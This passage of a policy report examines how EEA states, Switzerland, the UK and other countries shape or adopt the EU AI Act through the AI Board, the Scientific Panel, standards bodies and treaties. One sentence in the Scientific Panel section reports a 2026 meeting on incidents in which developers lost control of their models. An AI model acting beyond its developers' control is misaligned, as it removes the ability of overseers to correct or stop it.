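In July 2025, four months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, the three states sent the EU a joint paper on simplification. According to the minutes of the EEA Council, Commissioner Dombrovskis called their comments on the EU's simplification plans "highly useful". Iceland's foreign minister said at the same meeting that common rules should not stifle innovation in AI. The omnibus did ease the rules, but many companies and governments inside the EU had been demanding that too.

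No public document links any wording in the AI Act or the omnibus to these papers. The papers may still have had an effect, since officials rarely record whose arguments persuaded them. But the three states mostly supported what the Commission already wanted, and such support seldom changes a text.

### While Parliament and the Council negotiate

The three states have no seat in the European Parliament or the Council, where most of the bargaining over a law takes place. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from that November, shows what they missed. It collects comments on the first 29 articles and first four annexes of the proposed act from 17 member states, including Malta, which has about a tenth of Norway's population. The paper was for a restricted circle of officials, and the Council made only part of it public two months later.

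Norwegian diplomats can lobby friendly governments and members of the European Parliament, and the EEA Agreement lets either side ask for further talks in the Joint Committee at important stages. Members of the European Parliament and the three national parliaments meet in a separate parliamentary committee, which adopts resolutions. In November 2025 the EEA Council took note of the latest resolution without discussing it.

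Lobbying works best when a government knows early what it wants. When Norway concluded that the AI Act was relevant to the EEA, the Council had already had a position for almost a year and Parliament for several months. The two reached their deal in December 2023.

Norway has since lobbied hard over "European preference" rules, which favour European suppliers in public purchasing and subsidies. In its 2026 work programme, the government reports that it is pressing the Commission and the member states to avoid wording that would exclude the three states. The foreign minister concedes in the foreword that the difference between being inside and outside the EU has grown.

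Such pressure has had mixed results on EU trade measures. The EU exempted the three states from its limits on steel imports. In November 2025, however, the Commission restricted imports of ferro-alloys, metals used in steelmaking, from Norway and Iceland as well as from elsewhere. Both governments had objected from the start. The Commission had consulted them throughout, and Dombrovskis assured them that their concerns "have been clearly heard".

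### Implementing acts and the AI Board

When the Commission prepares detailed rules that it must put to a committee of EU member states, Article 100 of the EEA Agreement requires it to involve experts from the three EEA EFTA states as widely as possible in preparing the drafts. Only the EU member states vote. For the AI Act, the committee is the AI Committee, which gave its opinion on the Commission's 2025 regulation setting up the Scientific Panel.

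The three states also sit as observers in the AI Board, which discusses the Commission's guidelines and its draft delegated and implementing acts. The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) give them this status in the Board and all its sub-groups. Observers may speak and offer expertise but may not vote or suggest agenda items. If members ask before the agenda is settled, the chair can exclude observers from particular items, and the observers then receive minutes with those items removed.

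A vote on the Board has limited value, because the Board tries to decide by consensus, votes by simple majority only when it has to, and issues opinions that do not bind the Commission. An observer with a good argument can therefore achieve a fair amount if it sends someone who knows the subject. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the Board's first meeting shows that Norway sent its digitalisation ministry, Liechtenstein its office for financial innovation and digitalisation, and Iceland its diplomatic mission to the EU.

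All three attended again in March 2025, when the AI Office presented its plans for the code of practice on general-purpose models and for several guidelines. According to the European Commission's minutes, *AI Board meeting* (2025), several members asked for longer consultation periods. The minutes do not name the speakers or show what Norway argued. Norway already had a seat at the Board when, at the same meeting, the secretariats of two European Parliament committees asked to become observers. The Board put off its decision on their request.

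This seat does not depend on the AI Act being in the EEA Agreement. According to the European Commission, the three states still attend as observers. On 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, which apply from its next meeting, expected in early March. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes the main change, an elected chair with a two-year term, and mentions no changes for observers.

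Other countries can be observers too. Ukraine asked the Commission for observer status in March 2025 and attended its first high-level meeting that October, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Moldova followed in June 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported. The rules name the three EEA EFTA states as observers, while Ukraine and Moldova depend on the AI Office's agreement.

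Data protection offers a better model. When the GDPR entered the EEA Agreement in 2018, the Joint Committee gave the authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway all the rights of members of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) except to vote and to stand for chair or deputy chair. The EDPB records their positions separately. Its attendance list for the January 2026 meeting places them among the authorities of the EU states and lists only four Balkan authorities as observers (EDPB, 2026). The negotiators could ask for the same arrangement in the AI Board. This would end the risk of exclusion from sensitive items, which may well include the most important cases.

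### Codes of practice and the Scientific Panel

Governments have less control over the codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models with comments from about a thousand participants, and nationality mattered little. For example, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Norway's ministry publicised the Commission's consultation on the code in September 2024, so Norwegian companies and researchers could contribute directly.

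Governments contribute through the AI Board. According to the European Commission (2026), the second draft of the code on labelling AI content incorporated written feedback from hundreds of participants and observers, and contributions member states submitted through the Board. Observers have no vote when the Board assesses a finished code.

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on the largest models and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU and EEA EFTA state, if qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

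According to the European Commission's list of members, one is Norwegian, one is Icelandic and none is from Liechtenstein. Eleven members, out of a maximum of twelve, come from outside the EU and the EEA, including two Britons and one Swiss. In this case the EEA gives Norway and Iceland a position close to a member state's, while Switzerland competes for those twelve places with all other countries outside the EU and the EEA.

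The panel gives a government little influence, because its members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions. But an alert to the AI Office needs the support of a majority of the panel, and the Norwegian member's vote counts as much as each German member's. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The Norwegian member could take part in the discussion, although Norway's government had no say in it.

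### Technical standards, where Norway can vote

Some countries outside the EU have a vote on the AI Act's harmonised standards. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Turkey. Liechtenstein has no seat of its own.

A standard on AI goes through three stages:

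1. National bodies nominate experts to a joint committee on AI, whose working groups draft the text, usually by consensus.
2. Every national body asks its own companies, authorities and researchers for comments, and then comments and votes on the draft.
3. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a final vote.

To pass the final vote, a standard needs the support of at least 55% of the members voting, and the countries of those in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. The EU's Council uses the same percentages, so Norway's vote on a standard carries about as much weight as it would in the Council if Norway were an EU member.

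Norway's advantage over Switzerland and the UK grew in 2022, when the EU changed its standardisation law so that only the national bodies of EU and EEA states take the final decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission wanted to prevent undue influence from outside the EEA. The rule covers the AI Act's harmonised standards. Swiss and British experts can still draft and comment, and most of the content is worked out at those stages, but their national bodies should no longer decide whether such a standard passes.

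The Commission also limits what anyone can achieve through standards. It decides which standards to request and whether to publish the reference that gives a finished standard its legal effect. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications itself. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can advise on these decisions as permanent members of the Advisory Forum, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026).

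Time also limits a country's influence. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards by allowing publication straight after a successful vote in the second stage. The national comment period may therefore be a country's last chance to change the text. The Norwegian technology sector largely missed it in June 2026, although this was the only stage at which Norway had a real vote. A company such as Talvik can rarely spare an engineer for two years of committee meetings, so large companies tend to fill the working groups. A government that wants influence over AI rules could pay for experts from small companies and consumer groups to attend.

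### Consultation in the new Swiss treaties

Under the treaties signed in March 2026, Switzerland would gain rights much like those in Articles 99 and 100 of the EEA Agreement. The Commission would have to consult Swiss experts informally when drafting laws in the fields the agreements cover, and involve them in preparing delegated and implementing acts. Switzerland could also ask for an exchange of views in the joint committee before the EU adopts a law.

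These rights are limited to the scope of each treaty, so at most they would cover AI in products such as lifts, not hiring software or general-purpose models. They will not apply until both sides have ratified the package. Until then, Switzerland can influence the AI Act mainly through its standards experts, its seat on the panel and ordinary diplomacy.

### The democratic objection

In 2012 a Norwegian government commission led by the law professor Fredrik Sejersted reviewed the country's agreements with the EU in *Utenfor og innenfor* (NOU 2012:2). It found that Norway was bound to adopt EU policies and rules on a wide range of subjects without being a member or having a vote, and called this a democratic problem. It also found that the arrangement dampened political debate at home and made it hard to hold the government to account.

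In *The European Union's Non-Members* (2015), the University of Oslo political scientists Erik Oddvar Eriksen and John Erik Fossum and their co-authors ask whether states such as Norway are subject to a kind of hegemony. EU states give up some of their independence in return for a share in common decisions, while Norway gives up much the same independence in the fields that the EEA covers without receiving that share. Eriksen and Fossum regard Norway's subordination as largely self-inflicted because Norway chose this position, but they do not think that the choice makes it democratic.

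On this view, people should be able to see themselves as having made the laws they live under. Suppose a Dane and a Norwegian both want the EU to ban all police use of live facial recognition. The Dane can vote for a member of the European Parliament who agrees, and can vote against a Danish government that opposes the ban in the Council. Parliament supported a full ban in 2023, but the Council insisted on exceptions. The Norwegian could not vote for members of the Parliament, and the ministers in the Council do not answer to Norwegian voters.

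By the time an EU law reaches Norwegian politics, little is left to debate. The ministry asked for comments on the draft AI law a year after the EU had fixed the text. Arnesen and colleagues, the Oslo researchers, had to ask how much room remained for national rules. Parties have no reason to develop an AI policy that they cannot carry out. A minister can blame Brussels for an unpopular rule, even one the government privately welcomed. When parliament votes on the bill, it will know that a refusal could damage trade with the EU, Norway's main market. The objection is that consent given under such pressure is weak evidence of what people want.

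### Consent, refusal and the weight of one vote

Defenders of the EEA argue that Norway consents to each new EU rule it adopts. Its government must agree in the Joint Committee, and the AI Act also needs parliament's approval. Norwegians rejected EU membership in referendums in 1972 and 1994, but every parliament since 1992 has had a majority for the EEA. Defenders say a people can democratically decide to follow rules made elsewhere in return for market access. The latest official review, *Norge og EØS* (NOU 2024:7), by a committee led by Line Eldring, concluded that the agreement had served Norway well and was better than the Swiss, British and Canadian alternatives. It also recommended more openness and earlier involvement in EU law-making.

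This answers the charge that the EU imposes its law on Norway, but it only partly meets the democratic objection. Norway's parliament can accept or reject the AI Act but cannot amend it. Norway has never held a referendum on the EEA, and the youngest people who could vote in the 1994 referendum on EU membership are now 50. The 2024 committee compared the EEA only with looser arrangements because the government had not asked it to consider EU membership.

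Norway can also refuse an act, as it did with the postal directive. It has rarely done so openly, either because the rules usually suit it or because the consequences of refusing are too serious. The first explanation fits the AI Act better, since both industry associations and the data protection authority supported adopting it. But it is only by luck that the act suits Norway, and the next amendment may be less welcome.

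The counterargument that EU membership would add little influence is based on the numbers in the table, which compares Norway's position now with the one it would have as a member of an EU of 28 states.

| Body | Norway now | Norway as an EU member |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No commissioner | One commissioner, under current practice |
| Council | No seat | One of 28 votes, with about 1.2% of the population |
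| European Parliament | No members | About 15, as Denmark and Finland have |
| AI Committee | Takes part without a vote | A vote weighted as in the Council |
| AI Board | Observer | One of 28 votes |
| CEN and CENELEC | Votes | Votes |

Norway's vote would not have changed the outcome on the AI Act. Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it unanimously that May. With a population 1.2% the size of the EU's, Norway would rarely decide even a close vote.

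But small member states have their influence mainly before the final vote. Most of the text was settled in working parties, where Malta could comment on every article. Small states also take turns holding the Council presidency, which leads the negotiations. Cyprus, with about a million inhabitants, held it in the first half of 2026, and under its chairmanship the Council agreed its position on the AI omnibus on 13 March. Norway, which has more than five times as many people, learned the result when it was made public.

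The small weight of a single country's vote is also a poor reason to go without one. Denmark's vote weighs hardly more than Norway's would, and few Danes would give it up for that reason. The democratic objection is mainly about equal standing, which observer seats cannot provide. A government that adopts the AI Act without a vote should openly admit that it lacks equal standing and involve its parliament while the Commission is still drafting.

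## Which other countries could use either arrangement

A country willing to accept EU rules without a vote on them still needs a legal route to either arrangement. Under Article 128 of the EEA Agreement, a European state must first join the EU or EFTA. All existing parties, currently the EU, its 27 members and the three EEA EFTA states, must then ratify its entry. EFTA admits a new member only if Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland all agree. The Swiss treaties have no procedure for admitting other countries, so a country that wanted a similar arrangement would have to negotiate its own treaties.

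### What a country must bring

Close trade with the EU matters most, because both arrangements exist to make that trade easier. Norway sends two thirds of its exports to the EU. South Korea sends about a tenth, so it would be changing rules for its whole economy to help a small part of it.

EEA membership also requires a large civil service for the size of the country. A government that joined to adopt the AI Act would have to adopt the rest of single-market law, and the Joint Committee added about 640 acts in the year to May 2026. A treaty on one subject involves much less legislation. William Bain of the British Chambers of Commerce told the House of Lords European Affairs Committee that the UK expects to follow around 70 EU instruments on food, but warned that the Scottish and Welsh parliaments might struggle to put even that many into law (*Dynamic alignment*, 2026).

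Each arrangement involves judges the country does not control. The EEA EFTA states share the EFTA Court, and Switzerland would accept a joint tribunal that relies on the EU's Court of Justice to interpret EU law. Another country outside the EEA should expect the Swiss version, which the UK has also accepted.

Both arrangements include the free movement of people, with few exceptions. Liechtenstein may cap the residence permits it gives to EEA citizens each year because it is so small. In September 2023, Monaco and the EU suspended talks on an association agreement, largely because Monaco wanted to keep giving its own citizens and residents priority for jobs and housing.

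The EU also asks non-members that take part in the single market to pay to help its poorer members catch up. Ignacio García Bercero, a former director in the Commission's trade department, told the Lords committee that the EU does this because it has always worried that those members gain less from the market.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein do this through the EEA and Norway Grants, which total €3.268 billion for the seven years to April 2028, or about €467 million a year. Norway provides some 97% of the money, about €80 a year per inhabitant. Switzerland has agreed to pay CHF 130 million a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2029, and CHF 350 million a year, about CHF 38 per inhabitant, from 2030 to 2036, but it will owe these sums only if the new package takes effect. The grants and the Swiss contribution go to projects in poorer member states that donors and recipients agree on,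 not into the EU budget. Taking part in EU programmes, such as the one for research, costs extra.

At the Swiss rate, a country the size of the UK would pay about CHF 2.7 billion a year. No finance ministry would spend that on AI rules alone. But a country's payment depends on how extensive its agreement is. Under the draft food agreement, the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, the UK would pay only towards the EU agencies, information systems and activities it takes part in.

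### The EU's refusal of partial access

In April 2017, before the Brexit talks began, EU leaders ruled out letting a non-member take part in the single market sector by sector. They treat the free movement of goods, services, capital and people as one bargain, in which a country that gains from selling cars also accepts foreign workers and foreign competitors in services. If an outsider could take only the parts it liked, its companies would have an advantage over those inside, and some member states would ask for the same terms.

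García Bercero said in April 2026 that dynamic alignment essentially applies only to European countries that want to be part of the single market. For those countries, he saw "zero possibility" that the EU would accept something looser, such as recognising rules that differ from its own as equivalent.

Seven months later, the EU agreed to let the UK into a common food area without the free movement of people, so its refusal to grant partial access has limits. In return, the UK had to agree to follow EU food rules as they change and to give the Court of Justice a role in disputes. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) explains that the food agreement can't enter into force until both sides have ratified two others, on emissions trading and on a youth experience scheme. The EU had long wanted easier movement for young people. In May 2025 the UK Government had already published similar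 terms for a future electricity agreement: dynamic alignment, arbitration with a role for the Court of Justice, and a say in the preparation of rules. These terms look like the EU's standard offer for a single sector.

An agreement on AI alone would be harder to get on these terms, mainly because the EU would gain less from it. EU farmers sell a great deal of food to Britain, so border checks hurt them too, but AI companies that sell in the EU already have to follow the AI Act wherever they are based. The EU would gain mainly in enforcement, if the AI Office could inspect providers on the partner's territory.

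The act is also hard to separate from other EU law. It relies on the GDPR for personal data, on the EU's market surveillance regulation for inspections, and on the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices for testing. A treaty would have to include at least parts of all these laws. Because companies like Talvik sell software and services, the treaty would also open a services market without the free movement of people, the combination the EU has been most reluctant to grant.

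AI in products has better prospects. The EU has product-testing agreements with Japan, Australia and Canada, none of which has to follow EU law, accept the authority of its court or pay into its cohesion projects. Under these agreements, a laboratory in Osaka can certify some products against EU requirements. The EU could add AI to an existing agreement without letting the partner country into the single market.

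### The United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland still follows the EU's rules on goods, but Great Britain does not. This arrangement, set out in the Windsor Framework, avoids a hard border with Ireland.

The European Commission proposed adding the AI Act to the framework's list of EU laws. Barry Scannell, an expert in AI law, called the move "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" for business, because Northern Irish companies that wanted to sell AI products in the EU would have to comply anyway (Irish Legal News, *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*). In March 2026 the British technology minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament that the act would apply only "to a limited extent" and only if both sides agreed. Officials finished discussing the consequences in May (UK Government, *Joint Statement following the meeting of the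 Specialised Committee*, 2026). The EU and the UK adopted the decision on 10 November and postponed a similar one on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products (Cabinet Office, *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026*). The AI Act is therefore part of a treaty with the UK, which had not asked for it, but is not yet part of the EEA Agreement, although Norway has been waiting for it to be added.

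Amendments to a listed act normally apply automatically in Northern Ireland. But the AI Act was not yet on the list in July 2026, so the Northern Ireland Assembly treated only Article 3 of the omnibus, which amends the machinery regulation, as an update to existing law.

Scannell is right about exporters but overlooks companies in Great Britain that sell to Northern Ireland. From August 2028, a toy maker in Leeds whose toys use AI for a safety function may have to meet the act's high-risk rules to sell them in Belfast, even if it has never sold anything in the EU.

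Great Britain has not adopted the AI Act. Its two new agreements with the EU, on food and emissions trading, are due to apply in 2028 and do not cover AI, but they show what a British treaty on another subject would look like. If the UK declines to adopt a new EU act, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures", similar to the compensatory measures in the Swiss package. The UK can comment while the Commission drafts a rule, but as SPICe Spotlight's *Groundhog Day* (2025) pointed out, it has no right to take part in the Council or its preparatory bodies. Whoever ends the food agreement in its first ten years must normally pay the other side's costs of rebuilding the border checks.

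*The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) notes that the UK and the EU negotiated the food treaty in just over a year, although some people had predicted many years. It also reports that the UK government has raised the possibility of joining the customs union or the single market, or of rejoining the EU. According to *The UK-EU reset and the role of devolution* (Deb, 2026), the government announced that its bill to carry out the agreements would include a power to extend the law to future treaties with the EU. If the final law keeps that power, a treaty on AI in products would not need its own bill.

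### Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans

The EU wants candidate countries to adopt its law, which removes the hardest condition. They must be able to apply the AI Act by the day they join, but no treaty obliges them to apply it before then.

Under its growth plan for the Western Balkans, the EU offers up to €6 billion in grants and loans for 2024 to 2027, along with early access to parts of the single market, in return for reforms. It opened a single sector to Ukraine and Moldova in January 2026, when both joined the area in which people use their phones abroad at home prices. The EU can give candidates partial access without weakening its case for refusing it to others, because it expects candidates to accept all the obligations of membership eventually. A similar decision on AI seems possible once a candidate has a working AI law and an authority to enforce it. For these countries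 the EEA would be a detour, because they would have to join EFTA, pay contributions instead of receiving funds, and then leave EFTA to join the EU.

A candidate country may never become a member. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece, but Bulgaria then blocked the opening of its membership talks. A candidate that copied the whole AI Act today could spend a long time maintaining those rules without a vote on them. It would do better to pass the bans and transparency duties first, since complying with them costs little, and to adopt the high-risk rules as it gets closer to joining.

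### Turkey

Turkey has had a customs union with the EU since the end of 1995. It covers industrial goods but not services, and obliges Turkey to adopt the EU's legislation on technical barriers to trade. In return, the EU accepts certificates from approved Turkish testing bodies. Turkey pays no cohesion contribution, has no free movement of people with the EU and is not under the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice, although it must interpret rules that match the EU's as that court does.

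The AI Act does not apply in Turkey. Turkey's duty to follow EU product law plausibly covers the act's requirements for AI in lifts and toys, but not those for hiring software or general-purpose models. The question of what the duty covers will become urgent in August 2028, when the requirements for lifts and toys begin to apply. If Turkey has no matching rules by then, or the EU does not accept them, Turkish manufacturers could need a second assessment, as Swiss manufacturers will.

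Under its customs union with the EU, Turkey must apply the EU's external tariffs without a say in setting them. When the EU signs a trade agreement with another country, that country's goods can reach Turkey through the EU, but Turkish exporters get no matching access until Turkey negotiates its own agreement. In December 2016 the Commission asked the member states for a mandate to modernise the customs union, but they did not act on the request for years because relations with Turkey had worsened. Few countries would choose this arrangement for the sake of AI, but one that already has a customs union with the EU should check which EU rules the agreement obliges it to adopt.

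### Andorra and San Marino

Andorra and San Marino, with fewer than 130,000 people between them, come closest to copying the EEA. Their association agreement with the EU, on which negotiations ended in December 2023, would bring both into the single market. A joint committee for each country would add new EU acts to the agreement. But they would have no equivalent of the EFTA Surveillance Authority or the EFTA Court, and the Court of Justice would settle disputes. Signing was delayed, partly because member states disagreed over whether each of them had to ratify the agreement.

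Until the agreement is in force, neither country has a treaty duty to apply the AI Act. The EU adopted the act after the negotiations ended, so the joint committees would probably have to add it. Neither country has to set up the two-pillar supervision described earlier, and accepting EU bodies directly would make it much easier to accommodate the AI Office's powers. This would suit a state too small to run its own supervisor, but a larger state would find it hard to persuade its voters to accept it.

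### South Korea

South Korea wrote its own law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires companies to label AI-generated content. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea, much as Korean companies must in the EU.

Korea's law resembles the EU's only in outline. It has no list of banned uses like the EU's. Its safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 operations of training, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk only under the EU's rules. The highest fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

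None of this gives a Korean exporter any credit in the EU, where it has the same duties as Talvik. Korea cannot use the EEA or Swiss arrangement, because both are for European countries. It could seek a testing agreement like Japan's, which would help makers of devices and appliances. Without a closer arrangement, Korea keeps the freedom to change its law whenever it likes and can weigh the EU's experience first.

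### Joining the EU

A country that already follows most EU law could also join the EU and get a vote on its laws. Iceland has come closer to this than the other EEA EFTA states in recent years. It applied in 2009, after its banks collapsed, and a later government broke off the talks. On 29 August 2026, 52.8% of Icelandic voters rejected resuming them (Euronews, *Iceland says 'No'* (2026)), on a turnout of 82.5%. The next day Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir said her government would not reopen negotiations during its term (*Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026)).

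For AI, EU membership would have resolved nearly all the issues delaying Norway's law. The AI Act and its amendments would apply directly in Iceland, the AI Office could give orders to companies there, and Iceland would have a vote in the Council. But Iceland would also have to join the common fisheries policy and the customs union, and pay into the EU budget. Icelandic voters care far more about fishing grounds than about AI supervision, and it would be strange if AI decided the question of membership in any country. A government should treat membership as the answer to a larger problem that includes AI.

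### Choosing an instrument

A government can work through the choice in this order:

1. Decide which result it wants, such as protecting job applicants at home or sparing manufacturers a second test.
2. Count the companies and people who would benefit, separating products that need an outside certificate from software that does not.
3. Pass whatever national law can achieve alone, because this needs nobody's consent.
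4. Ask the Commission informally whether it would negotiate, and what it would want in return.
5. Ask parliament whether it would accept the court, the payments and, for the deeper treaties, free movement.
6. Choose the lightest instrument that achieves the aim and meets its conditions, and make one office responsible for watching for the first sign of failure.

The table lists the instruments from lightest to heaviest. The instrument in the second row relies on a provision of the AI Act that lets the Commission and national authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with them.

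| Aim | Lightest instrument | Minimum conditions | Likely failure | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people at home | National law copying the act | A regulator with staff; acceptance of EU providers and certificates | The copy goes out of date | The EU proposes an amendment and no ministry starts on a bill |
| Hear early about dangerous systems | Confidentiality arrangement between regulators | Secrecy rules that the EU trusts | The EU shares little | The regulator learns of an incident from the press |
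| Certify products for the EU at home | Agreement on testing | Competent laboratories; EU consent | No laboratory qualifies for AI | No applications a year after signing |
| One test for both markets | Mutual recognition with a duty to update | Equivalent product rules; arbitration; EU consent | The EU lets the agreement lapse | A new EU product law with no update on the committee's agenda |
| Treat software exporters as EU companies | The whole act by treaty, through the EEA or an association agreement | A European country; free movement; a shared or foreign court; payments; capacity for all single-market law | Long delays and gaps in supervision | No agreed adaptation text when the act starts to apply in the EU |
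| A vote on the rules | EU membership | Consent of every member state and, usually, of the voters | A veto or a lost referendum | One member state blocks a routine step |

If a country fails to get mutual recognition, it is sometimes sensible to ask instead for an agreement on testing, which requires less of the EU.

### Great Britain as an example

The British government might want companies in Great Britain to sell products with AI in Northern Ireland and the EU without a second assessment, which is a realistic aim now that the AI Act is on the Windsor Framework's list.

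The gain would go to makers of lifts, toys, medical devices and similar goods, not to software companies, which narrows the choice. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey of over 600 firms, 56% of exporters thought that following EU rules by default would help them trade more, against 33% of firms that don't export. But the survey was about EU rules in general, and food exporters have more to gain than most because they pay for health certificates on their shipments, while AI companies have no such cost on each sale. Bain put the cost of one export health certificate at £200, and of the certificates for one mixed lorry load at around £1,400.

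The government could do part of this alone by copying the EU's AI requirements for products into British rules. UKICE's *Alignment and Divergence Report* (2026) describes this kind of voluntary alignment, without EU oversight, as one pillar of the government's policy on product regulation. The report also describes how, without alignment, technical barriers gradually appear in trade with both the EU and Northern Ireland as the EU adopts new product standards and Great Britain doesn't. Copying the rules would let a Leeds manufacturer build one version of a toy for both markets, but the EU still would not accept a British laboratory's certificate for it.

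Either arrangement requires the EU's consent. In the 2020 trade talks, the UK asked for mutual recognition of testing and the EU refused. The UK government has since accepted dynamic alignment and a role for the Court of Justice in food, the two concessions the EU would most likely demand for products. It still rejects the free movement of people, which rules out joining the EEA for now.

The best fit is therefore mutual recognition with a duty to update, limited to the product sectors where the AI Act applies and negotiated along with the rest of product testing. The EU would probably ask for something in return, as it did with the youth scheme. If it refused mutual recognition, the British government could ask for a testing agreement like Japan's, but British manufacturers would still have to meet both sets of rules wherever they differed. The EU's next changes to the AI Act for medical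 devices would be an early test. If the Commission would not discuss how an agreement should deal with those changes, the government would know before signing that the agreement might not last.
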